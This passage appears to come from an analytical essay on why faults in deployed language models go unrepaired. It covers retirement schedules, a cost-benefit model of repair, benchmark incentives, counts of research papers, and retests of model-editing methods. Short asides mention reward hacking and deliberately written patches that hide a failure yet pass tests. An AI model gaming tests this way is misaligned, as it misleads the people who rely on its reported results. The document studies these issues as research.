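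Developers also withdraw old models on a schedule. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates of its Claude models, and the company promises at least 60 days' notice. Judging by the dates in their names, Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Opus 3 and Haiku 3, both from early 2024, had lasted about two years. OpenAI's schedule is similar. *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes a shutdown date of December 11, 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, a lifespan of 16 months.

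Keeping an old model running is expensive too. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number served, and it retires old ones to free capacity for new releases. In a 2026 announcement, *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gives reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons for retiring a batch of older ones.

Suppose engineers find a fault six months after a model's release and need two more months to repair it carefully. The repaired model might have four to eight months of use left. The same engineers could have spent that time on its successor, which will cost less to run and serve users for longer.

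There are two good objections to this argument. The price figures measure the cost of reaching a benchmark score, and a cheaper model with the same score can give the same wrong dose. Releasing a successor also does not remove the old model. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models, including five versions of Opus, so a fault they shared would remain after any one of them was retired.

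Replacement also burdens people other than the developer. Customers have to test the new model and adapt their products to it. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model takes it away from users who value it and researchers in the middle of studies, and that it creates safety risks. A developer that ignores these burdens will replace models too readily, just as it will repair too little if it ignores the harm that faults do to other people.

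### When repair pays

Whether waiting makes sense depends on the fault, and a simple test captures most of what matters. Repair benefits society when

h(L + qL′) > C

Here h is the harm the fault causes each month, L is the number of months the model has left, and L′ is its successor's lifetime. The chance that the successor would inherit the fault and that today's fix would carry over to it is q. C is the cost of the repair, including testing and side effects. The developer gains only if the left-hand side multiplied by s, the developer's own share of the harm, is greater than C. That share includes lost customers, damage to its reputation and any legal liability.

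Suppose the chatbot's wrong doses do $50,000 of harm a month and the chatbot has four months left. Its successor will last 12 months, and there is a 60% chance that the fault would pass to the successor and that the fix would carry over. The repair therefore prevents an expected 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.2 months of harm, or $560,000. If the repair costs $300,000, the net benefit to society is $260,000. But a developer that bears 20% of the harm avoids $112,000 of it, so it loses $188,000 on the repair. It would need to bear about 54% of the harm to break even.

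The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one or two of these invented figures at a time.

| Change to the example | Benefit to society | Benefit to developer | Who gains from the repair? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | $560,000 | $112,000 | Society only |
| No chance of carrying over (q = 0) | $200,000 | $40,000 | Neither |
| q = 0, but the model has 12 months left | $600,000 | $120,000 | Society only |
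| Repair costs $100,000 | $560,000 | $112,000 | Both |
| Every later model may also inherit the fault | $1,100,000 | $220,000 | Society only |

When q is zero, waiting for the replacement is the better choice, because four months of harm cost less than the repair. This no longer holds once q exceeds one in six, or if the fault is discovered early in the model's life. The last row assumes an endless series of 12-month successors, each with the same 60% chance, and the developer still loses money.

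A developer could also leave the current model alone and correct the fault while training the next one. Suppose this would produce the same $360,000 of benefit in the successor at a lower cost. Waiting allows $200,000 of harm in the meantime, so it is better for society only if it saves more than $200,000 of the repair cost, which here means correcting the successor for less than $100,000. This seems quite possible, since the developer has to train and test the new model anyway.

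A developer can also have too much incentive to repair. If a hasty repair breaks something else and users bear most of the damage, the developer's own cost is lower than C, so it may make repairs that do more harm than good. A filter that reduces complaints about wrong doses while blocking thousands of correct ones is a similar case.

### What keeps a fault alive

The value of q depends first on whether the successor would have the fault. If the chatbot picked up the adult limit from a confusing web page, its successor will probably train on the same page. Developers also train new models on answers written by existing ones, which can also pass on a wrong dose.

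Whether a fix would carry over to a new model depends on its form. An edit to a few weights fits one model and will probably be useless for a successor trained from scratch. Corrected training examples can be used in the next round of training. A filter can stay in place in front of the new model, but it will still produce false alarms.

The cheapest repair may therefore be the one that lasts least. Suppose a developer could either edit the chatbot's weights for $30,000, with no chance of the repair carrying over, or spend $300,000 on corrected training data, with the 60% chance of carrying over used above. Society would gain a net $170,000 from the edit and $260,000 from the data. But the developer would make $10,000 on the edit and lose $188,000 on the data, so it will choose the edit. The result resembles the capability trap, although this developer fully understands the consequences.

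A model's remaining life, L, can extend past its official retirement date. Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they manage, independently of Anthropic's. Anthropic kept Opus 3 accessible after retiring it in January 2026 and hopes eventually to make other past models publicly available again, which would also bring back their faults. Models that customers have derived from an older model can also outlast it.

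Developers cannot force users to retire an open-weight model, so L could be many years. But they also cannot install a repair on other people's copies, so it helps only those who download the new version. Suppose a faulty open-weight chatbot will stay in use for three years, doing the same $50,000 of harm a month. If users responsible for a quarter of that harm switch to the repaired version immediately, the repair prevents $450,000 of harm, even if no later model inherits the fault. That is more than the $300,000 the repair costs, but a developer that earns nothing from those copies has little financial reason to pay for it.

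## What studies of published papers show about novelty, benchmarks and repair

The priority rule leaves open what counts as an advance. Machine learning researchers usually settle that with a benchmark.

### How a benchmark turns work into credit

A benchmark is built from examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the animals in them, divided into a training set and a test set. Researchers can use the training set however they like. They then run their models on the test set and report the scores, which are ranked in a public table. Because all the models are tested on the same examples, anyone can repeat the comparison, and a reviewer can see at once whether a new method beat the previous best. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarks the field's "iron rule", a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, because researchers justify new methods largely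 by outperforming the best existing ones.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, describe benchmark performance as a form of scientific capital, which researchers seek and others use to rank them. Government funders introduced benchmarking after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in support for the field, to find out what their grants were achieving. Benchmarks also made it easier for newcomers to take part. A wealthy institution could pay to collect and label a dataset, and a student elsewhere could compete on it without waiting years for experts to agree that an idea was good.

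### Why repair is hard to rank

Suppose several research groups want to compare ways of correcting a chatbot that recommends an adult dose of a painkiller for a six-year-old. They all need the same faulty model. If a company hosts the chatbot, its staff may change it before the groups finish, and outsiders cannot alter its weights. The groups could download an open-weight model, which would not change, but it may not have the same fault.

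Researchers also need a record of real failures. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that only companies hold the logs of users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal test results. Without these, researchers studying answers about children's medicines, for example, have to invent the questions, which may not resemble what worried parents type.

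Even if the groups had access to the model and the failures, they would struggle to agree on a score. One method might correct 95% of the wrong doses but introduce errors into 2% of the answers that were right, while another corrects 80% and introduces no errors. Their ranking depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The ranking would also soon be out of date, because a hosted language model often lasts little more than a year. By comparison, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supported research for nearly a decade.

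Repair can be benchmarked, however. Researchers have built benchmarks for model editing, although these have serious flaws, and the repair of ordinary code is an established field. *Automated Program Repair* (2024) reviewed 118 papers on software that fixes other software. Researchers in that field can save an unchanging copy of a faulty program and share it with tests that a repaired version must pass.

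*RoboBugBench* (2026) tests repairs to 33 bugs in real robot software. Its tests cover both what the faulty program gets wrong and what it already gets right, so they can catch a patch that fixes one behaviour but breaks another. Three language models tried to repair the bugs, and none of their successful patches broke anything that the tests covered. At least one model succeeded on all six bugs where the program only had to avoid crashing, but on just 8 of the 27 where the program had to behave correctly.

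Some of those successes may be false, since patches deliberately written to hide a failure without fixing it also passed the tests. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every question about medicine would get a perfect score on a test that only counts wrong doses.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research, invite gaming, perpetuate biases and give large companies an advantage. But Hardt argues that competition on benchmarks has been the main way the field advances, so anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

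Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. More than 15,000 papers tested models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Popular models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking largely agreed with those on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

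This strongly supports using benchmarks to choose between designs, but it is less useful for repair. A pharmacist wants to know how often the corrected chatbot still recommends the wrong dose for a child. That error rate is an absolute figure, and absolute figures failed to carry over even between similar datasets. A developer could still use a ranking of repair methods to decide which one to try first.

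Hardt also thinks that language models have put benchmarks in crisis. The models train on much of the web, so one may score well because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. This would complicate tests of repairs, because the extra training changes the weights and could remove the fault or undo the correction.

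In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can change the ranking of the top models. When one model grades another that is at least as good as the grader, even the best statistical correction for the grader's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-labelled answers would.

### What papers valued before ChatGPT

Several studies have examined what researchers emphasise in their papers and how they test their models. These studies sampled papers from 2022 or earlier, so the findings describe the field's habits before chatbots came into wide use.

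In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and marked every quality the text presented as desirable. They marked performance in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88% and novelty in 77%. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no societal need, and 98 mentioned no possible harms.

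Pairs of readers checked 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about values. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was a moderate 0.45. The readers agreed more closely on which values were most common, so the broad ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

All 100 papers were highly cited, so the figures show what successful papers emphasise but not whether novelty made them successful. Birhane and colleagues would have needed a comparison group of rarely cited papers to test this. Building on past work was also more common than novelty, which suggests that the field is not interested only in new ideas, though extending a method is different from going back to correct it.

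In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) examined the values expressed in 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They chose ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used word lists to find the values in the rest. AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Interdisciplinary computing fields were less likely than traditional ones to mention novelty and more likely to mention openness.

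Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches miss values that authors express subtly. The word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 against the hand labels, where 1 is perfect, and beat a prompted language model on at least five of the ten values.

Maintenance and repair are not among the ten values. Jiang and colleagues drew the list from qualities that came up often in 100 sampled abstracts, so the omission weakly suggests that the abstracts seldom emphasized repair. But their method could easily have missed repair, because they treat phrases such as "propose a technique" as signs of novelty. An abstract that proposes a technique for correcting faulty models would count as evidence that the field values novelty.

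*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from conferences held between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on images. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 tested it on the same kind of data it was trained on and 53 tested it on a different kind; some did both. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or a similar measure of variation. Hutchinson and colleagues also noticed, without counting, that few papers analysed individual errors.

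They suggest that researchers mostly asked whether one learning method was better than another, which is a reasonable scientific question. Someone repairing a model needs to know which errors it makes, how much each one matters and whether a fall in the error rate is due to more than chance. Accuracy, the most common type of measure in the sample, helps little with this because it counts a dangerous dose and a harmless slip as one error each.

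Koch and colleagues used the public catalogue Papers With Code to study which datasets researchers worked with between 2015 and 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all datasets get equal use and 1 if a single dataset gets all of it. By 2020 the median for a research task was 0.60, and they estimate that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In one analysis, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses. Concentration rose more slowly, if at all, in language research, where people more often built datasets for the task at hand.

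Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration on a few datasets is healthy, because a shared measure works only if many people use it. But researchers kept creating new datasets and used them less than the established ones, which is a problem for repair. A collection of real chatbot failures could easily go underused too, unless a prominent institution released it.

### Nine thousand papers on generative AI

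The study by Strauss and colleagues comes closest to a count of research on deployed models. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (*IEEE Access*, 2026), uses the same sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers have authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

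Strauss and colleagues searched for safety and reliability papers using keywords such as "risk" and "testing", then had a language model remove irrelevant ones, which left 1,178. The model sorted these into eight categories using only titles and abstracts. The researchers conclude that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing before release, and neglect what happens once people use the products. Their best-known figure is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms, compared with 6% of university papers.

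The 4% is 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on all aspects of generative AI, most of which had nothing to do with safety. It therefore does not support the claim in the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), that 96% of the companies' safety output stops at concerns that arise before deployment. Strauss and colleagues obtained the 4% by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, not from the language model's sorting.

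| Area | Some of the search words | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical | hospital, clinician | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | disinformation, phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, factual error | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 15 | 7 | 85% |
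| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial | marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | copyrighted material | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The search is too broad in some places and too narrow in others. Only about a quarter of the medical papers counted as safety research, and the rest could include a paper on a model that summarises hospital notes more accurately. The medical search would miss a paper on children's doses that mentions patients and pharmacists but not hospitals or clinicians.

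The last column also allows a rough correction to the 96%. If its percentages hold for the companies alone, about 32 of their matching papers were safety research. The companies had 255 safety papers in total, so the share would be about 12%, which is still low but three times the share the summary implies.

The finding that companies concentrate on the period before release depends on the language model and on how Strauss and colleagues defined the categories. They called one category "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" and used it for work on making models helpful and harmless, whenever that work took place. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o with further post-training while people were using it. A paper on training excessive flattery out of a deployed chatbot could therefore count as work done before deployment. They also treated reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers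 wanted, inconsistently, placing it in the alignment category but also using it as a search term for risks in use.

Strauss and colleagues used two other language models to examine papers on testing more closely, and found that between 15% and 35% dealt substantively with issues after deployment.

Strauss and colleagues do not report checking the sorting by hand, and they name three different OpenAI models as the sorter in different parts of the paper. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) reports a check of this kind. A language model classified 191 papers by their main type of claim, then a person classified them again without seeing its answers. The two agreed 81% of the time. That is respectable for a difficult judgement, but a category that holds only a few per cent of papers could still contain many errors.

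Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they did include had 17,709 citations in total. The omission hardly changes the number of papers, but it makes their comparisons of influence unreliable.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering. This may be the most relevant detail for repair, because many system-level fixes involve such work. Judging by their titles, two of the papers are about screening advertisements at Google, one is about open-source software projects, and one is about toxic content. All four seem to concern what people post, so the database may contain no papers on filtering a chatbot's answers, or the search may have missed them.

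None of the eight categories is repair, so the 4% does not measure how much research is about repair. A study of how persuasive a chatbot is would count as research on risks in use, but a method for correcting false facts in a model's weights could be left out of the 4%. Strauss and colleagues also exclude system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's tests and safeguards, which might well describe corrections.

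The sample is also getting old. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) estimates that the field's output doubles every two to three years. At that rate, researchers were publishing about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much per year by December 2026 as when the sample ended. Companies may also have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cited a report that the company was holding back research to protect its competitive position.

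Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of deployed systems on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Their counts are weak evidence for the commercial explanation, because universities have no chatbot sales to protect, yet their share was only two percentage points higher than companies'. As they argue, universities could be held back by lack of access to companies' data. If so, we can't learn much from the comparison about how much commercial incentives matter.

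### What a count of repair papers would need

There appears to be no published count of papers on repairing deployed models, though research on the subject exists. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) cites repair methods such as Arachne, Apricot and MetaRepair, as well as several studies of regressions between versions of a model. A simple search would not give an accurate count, because the titles of the cited works variously refer to repair, fixing, editing or adapting weights, and a search for "repair" would also return hundreds of papers about ordinary code.

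Counting research on repair first requires a rule for what to include. A new editing method tested only on a small laboratory model is research on repair, but it has not improved any deployed model. It would be sensible to count new methods, corrections to particular deployed models, and later checks on whether those corrections lasted as three separate groups. If the preference for named originators carries over to machine learning, new methods should far outnumber the other two groups.

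*A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025), from the neighbouring field of software repair, offers a useful template for counting papers on model repair. It lists reasons for excluding 408 records, including 141 that were not about software repair. A second author checked the details recorded for each remaining paper, and a third helped with borderline cases. The survey excluded 65 records because they only tested or compared existing methods. A count of model repair papers would need to include such studies, since some might check whether fixes last.

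Sorting errors can also badly distort the count of a rare category. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 papers are about repair, and that a language model finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 160 papers correctly and 490 by mistake, so repair will seem to make up 6.5% of the field instead of 2%. To correct the count, people would have to read every flagged paper and a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many the model had missed.

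The count would not show whether repair earns researchers less credit than similar new work. Comparing acceptance rates, for instance, would require data on rejected papers, which many conferences do not release.

Even a perfect count of papers would leave out corrections that companies make without writing one. After adjusting for authorship, Strauss and colleagues found only 64 papers from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic in more than five years.

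## Retests of methods for correcting models

Since 2021, researchers have published more than 20 methods for model editing, one kind of repair, many with reported success rates close to 100%. Low credit therefore doesn't simply keep researchers away from repair. But they earn credit for a new method when it beats earlier ones on a benchmark, which is different from correcting a fault that someone has found in use. Several groups have now retested these methods under conditions closer to use, and most of the methods did much worse.

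### How an edit works

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) in a question into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, which transform them and mix in information from earlier tokens. The most common approach to editing, locate-then-edit, begins by finding where in the stack the answer is decided. Researchers alter the numbers at one token and one layer at a time and note which alteration changes the answer most. The token with the most effect is usually the last one in the name of the question's subject.

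*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. An unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the editors want to change this to "English". Because the new answer is deliberately false, a model that gives it almost certainly got it from the edit. Let k be the list of numbers that reaches the chosen layer at the decisive word, "Darrieux", and W the weights there, so that the layer's output is Wk. The editors first search for an output, m, that would lead the rest of the model to say "English". They then look for a change to the weights, Δ, that makes the layer produce m when it receives k.

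A change that did only this might alter what the model says about everyone else, so the objective has a second term. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, a later paper by much of the same team, write it as choosing Δ to minimise

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the facts to edit, and it is zero when the new weights give the desired output for each. The second runs over a large sample of other text, often from Wikipedia, and it is zero when the change has no effect there. The number λ sets how much the second sum counts. A formula gives the best Δ directly, so this step needs no training.

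The two terms can conflict. Suppose each list is a single number, with W = 1, k = 2 and a desired output of 6. The first term alone gives Δ = 2. If one unrelated fact also has k = 2 and λ is 1, the best compromise is Δ = 1. The edited output then reaches only 4, and the unrelated output also moves from 2 to 4. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, so two facts can differ in many ways. The more they differ, the more an edit can change one without changing the other.

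### A test that supplied the answers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits correct mistakes that models actually make. They took 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and kept the ones each model got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. The models were versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 with seven or eight billion weights.

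The retest covered six methods. ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods, and FT-M is a restricted form of further training. MEND trains a second network to propose changes to the weights, while GRACE and WISE store new answers in components added to the model. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so edits could not interfere with one another.

By the usual tests, about 96% of the edits succeeded. When the edited models had to answer as they would in use, the average success rate was 38.5% on Llama-2 and almost the same across all three models. On Llama-2, FT-M corrected 61% of the mistakes, ROME 59% and GRACE 1%. Realistic testing also cut the scores on two established editing benchmarks from about 96% to 44% and 56%, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

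Yang and colleagues varied four features of the test to find the cause, using Llama-3 and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table adds one realistic condition to the row above, and the figures are percentages.

| Condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
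| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A judge marks the answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Researchers usually test an edit by asking the question in exactly the words they used to make the edit. A deployed model also receives other text, such as a system prompt, and adding such text was enough to make most of GRACE's edits fail.

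The usual test also feeds the model the correct words as it answers, a practice called teacher forcing. For example, one question asks whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. If the edited model begins with "Pablo", the tester replaces it with "Horacio" and asks for the next word. "Coppola" is now much easier to produce, and the model gets credit for it. Teacher forcing is useful in training, but users have no correct answer to feed in, so when they ask a question, one wrong word tends to lead to another.

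Scoring was lenient as well. The usual score is the proportion of tokens that match the correct answer, so "Horacio Gómez" would earn about half marks, and a reply to a question about medicines would earn some credit for the right unit even if the number was wrong. Yang and colleagues instead used another language model to grade each answer as right or wrong.

Finally, testers usually cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer. When replies were not cut off, edited models often kept generating text past that point. One correctly named the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

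In Yang and colleagues' figures, cutting replies short inflated the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by 18 to 23 points, while teacher forcing, which they particularly emphasize, inflated them by 8 to 14. The split depends partly on the order in which the conditions are added, and the two practices overlap, because teacher forcing feeds in the correct words and so also fixes the length of the reply. Repeating a name is a smaller fault than giving a wrong one, so the strictest score may understate how often an edit put in the right fact.

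Developers would need to make many edits to the same model. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the average success rate in realistic testing was 9.3%. FT-M reached 40.5%, and the other five methods averaged less than 3%. On average, the models also kept only about a fifth of their answers to unrelated questions. Most of that average came from GRACE, which left unrelated answers unchanged but made hardly any successful edits. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add 100 edits in five batches, the first batch worked well initially but became less effective as they added later batches.

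### Edits that ignore the word "not"

An edited model can also pass a test of the exact fact without having learned it in any useful sense. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues applied nine locate-then-edit methods to two models, making 2,000 edits on each of four datasets, and added "not" to the prompts. A model that has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with another language.

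On three of the datasets, the edited versions of Llama-3 gave the new answer for 52–89% of the negated questions, compared with 78–98% of the ordinary ones. In the reverse experiment, the edits stated that the language was not English, but the models still answered "English" to most of the ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the objective ties "Darrieux" to "English", and that the words in between have almost no effect on the edit.

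Their conclusion that every method collapses on all four datasets goes too far, because on the fourth, the edited models gave the new answer to negated questions only 4% to 8% of the time. The main results also lack an unedited model for comparison. Small language models may handle "not" badly anyway, so an unedited one might well complete the negated sentence with "French".

In another test, whose results are harder to explain away, they asked edited versions of a different model, Qwen2.5, whether the new fact was true or false. After editing with MEMIT on one dataset, the model gave the new answer 93% of the time but judged it true only 37% of the time. The right reply was always "true", so random guessing would have scored 50%. The edit had changed what the model said in one context but left its other judgements about the fact largely unchanged. A chatbot edited this way might give the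 correct children's limit for a painkiller when asked directly, then approve the adult dose when a parent asks whether it is safe for their child.

### Damage that the usual scores miss

Researchers usually check for side effects by testing the edited model on unrelated questions with fixed answers. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues shows that this check misses much of the damage because scores can start too low to fall much further. In one popular set of questions, the unedited Llama-3 could correctly answer only about a third, and even on those its reply matched the official wording just 0.5% of the time, since a model may write "MIT" where the answer key has the full name.

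Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT at five values of λ, the weight on leaving other facts alone. The largest value was 10,000 times the smallest, but the usual scores moved by less than five points. The researchers then checked whether the model's most likely first token in reply to an unrelated question was the same as in an earlier version of the model. As λ fell, agreement dropped from 95% to 74% on one dataset and from 83% to 29% on the other.

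The choice of measure can change which method looks safer. On the second dataset, AlphaEdit scored slightly better than MEMIT on the usual measures of side effects, but it preserved the first token in 33% of cases, compared with 46% for MEMIT. But the new measure covers only the start of a reply, and it counts a harmless change of phrasing the same as a new error. A developer would still have to find out which changed answers had become wrong.

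### Half a million edits

The collapse after 1,000 edits seems to be a weakness of particular methods. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, made about 20,000 successive edits to each of several models, 100 at a time. MEMIT's score fell below 1% on all four datasets for both Mistral and Llama-3. Three newer methods, RLEdit, UltraEdit and the team's own StableEdit, mostly avoided such a collapse. After 500,000 edits, StableEdit scored between 71% and 75% on three models. In a separate check, Llama-3's results on five general language tasks stayed close to those of the unedited model through 30,000 edits.

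The three methods share a step that older locate-then-edit methods lack. For each edit, they compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the layer's output. They keep running estimates of the gradients' average and spread, and use both to rescale each new gradient. This removes the component that all edits share, so unrelated edits interfere less. Early edits help later ones by improving the running estimates. When Ma and colleagues removed this step from StableEdit, its score on one dataset fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same as an unedited model's.

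An unedited model can score 39%, so these figures are hardly comparable with those in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which tested the model only on questions it had got wrong. Ma and colleagues cite that study's criticism of token matching but keep the older scores so that readers can compare their results with previous work. We therefore can't tell how StableEdit would do in realistic testing.

The check for side effects has a similar problem. On a dataset of true-or-false claims, the score for leaving Mistral's unrelated answers unchanged rose from 2% before any editing to 84% after 20,000 edits. A measure of preservation should start at 100% and could only fall from there. The edits had probably taught the model to answer in the expected format. Questions that required combining two facts were much harder than direct ones. StableEdit answered 37% of them correctly, compared with 30% for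 the version whose edits had no effect.

### Outdated commands in code

These studies mostly edit encyclopaedia facts, some of them invented. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, chose a fault that programmers encounter in practice. Models that write code often recommend outdated commands, such as torch.svd, which the developers of the PyTorch library plan to remove. For each of three small coding models, the team collected between 905 and 1,401 unfinished programs that the model reliably completed with an outdated command, then tried ten ways of correcting the model.

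The four locate-then-edit methods produced the new command less than 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues think this is because code rarely has a clear subject, like "Darrieux", to which a method can attach the new answer. The most successful of the ten methods was AdaLoRA, a general technique for further training with little compute, which was not designed for editing facts. It succeeded on 98% to 99% of the programs used to make the edits and on 58% to 74% of other programs that needed the same command. But on unrelated programs, the models produced the same command as before only about half the time. Confining the training to layers that mattered mainly for the command in question raised this to between 80% and 88%.

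The team also tested a system-level fix in which software scans the model's output for an outdated command, substitutes the new one and has the model continue from there. In programs that needed the command but weren't used to make the edit, this rule got it right about 97% of the time, compared with 74% to 84% for the improved edit, and it barely changed unrelated output. The edit reproduced the whole line of code far more often than the rule in the programs used to make the edit, but slightly less often in other programs. The rule needs an up-to-date list of commands, and it delays every suggestion because the software has to check each completion before showing it.

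### Keel

A developer could also refuse to release any edit that fails a fresh test. *Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a repair method that includes this rule. The fault was in two small models that answer questions about images. Both often repeated themselves until they reached the limit on reply length. The smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights, reached the limit on 47% of a sample of 512 questions, and most of those replies ended in repetition. Nobody had planted this fault, so there was no earlier working version to restore.

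In Keel, an AI agent (GPT-6 Astra) receives a description of the symptom and up to 40 test runs. It may change most of the weights but may not train the model. Separate software compares the edited model with the original on 1,000 questions the agent has never seen. To pass, an edit must raise accuracy and cut the share of replies that hit the limit by more than two standard errors, a drop unlikely to happen by chance. Of 17 runs on the original weights, nine produced an edit that passed, two produced an edit that failed, and six ended with no edit.

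The accuracy requirement is weak because any gain satisfies it. The edit chosen for the smaller model gained 2.6 points, with a standard error of 1.7. But the improvement carried over to six separate benchmarks, where repetitive replies fell from 26% to 4% and average accuracy rose from 48.2% to 51.9%. The larger model gained 5.2 points. A simpler fix, interrupting any reply that runs too long and requiring an answer, leaves the weights unchanged. It did slightly better than the edit alone on both models, and combining the two worked better than either alone on the larger model.

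Keel may have succeeded partly because repetition is easier to correct than a false fact. Repetition affected so many replies that a few hundred questions were enough to show whether an edit worked. In one session, the agent compared edited and original models 31 times. Repetition clearly fell in 18 comparisons, while accuracy clearly rose in only one. A false fact comes up in few conversations, people can ask about it in many ways, and fully correcting it also means correcting everything that follows from it.

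This difference matters for the chatbot that gave a six-year-old the adult dose. If it did so because it fails to register patients' ages, a developer could measure that failure across many drugs, much as Fan and colleagues measured repetition. If the chatbot instead has one wrong number for one drug, the fault is narrower but harder to correct everywhere it appears. Keel's tests covered only questions about images, so they could have missed damage to other abilities.

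### Misplaced credit or a hard problem

One interpretation of these results is that researchers produced the new, high-scoring methods that the credit system rewards. GRACE and WISE had near-perfect scores on the usual tests but did worst on realistic ones, well behind a restricted form of ordinary further training. On outdated commands, a general training technique beat the methods designed for editing. This did not require anyone to cheat. Researchers who want to show an improvement have to use the same test as earlier papers, so a flawed test can remain in use after its flaw is known, as happened in the work on StableEdit.

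The other reading is that repair is technically hard and the field is correcting itself normally. *The Mirage of Model Editing* cites warnings about side effects from as early as 2023, and it appeared at a leading conference, so criticism can earn credit too. Later methods made real progress on long series of edits. If credit were the only obstacle, fair tests should have found some unfashionable method that had worked well all along. The best candidate, FT-M, corrected only 56% to 61% of mistakes when they were edited one at a time, and after 1,000 edits it failed to preserve most of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

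The credit system probably explains the inflated scores better than technical difficulty does, but technical difficulty is probably the better explanation for the low rate of real success. The usual tests made editing look nearly solved, which may have drawn effort away from the problems that remained, but we don't know how much more progress researchers would have made with better tests.

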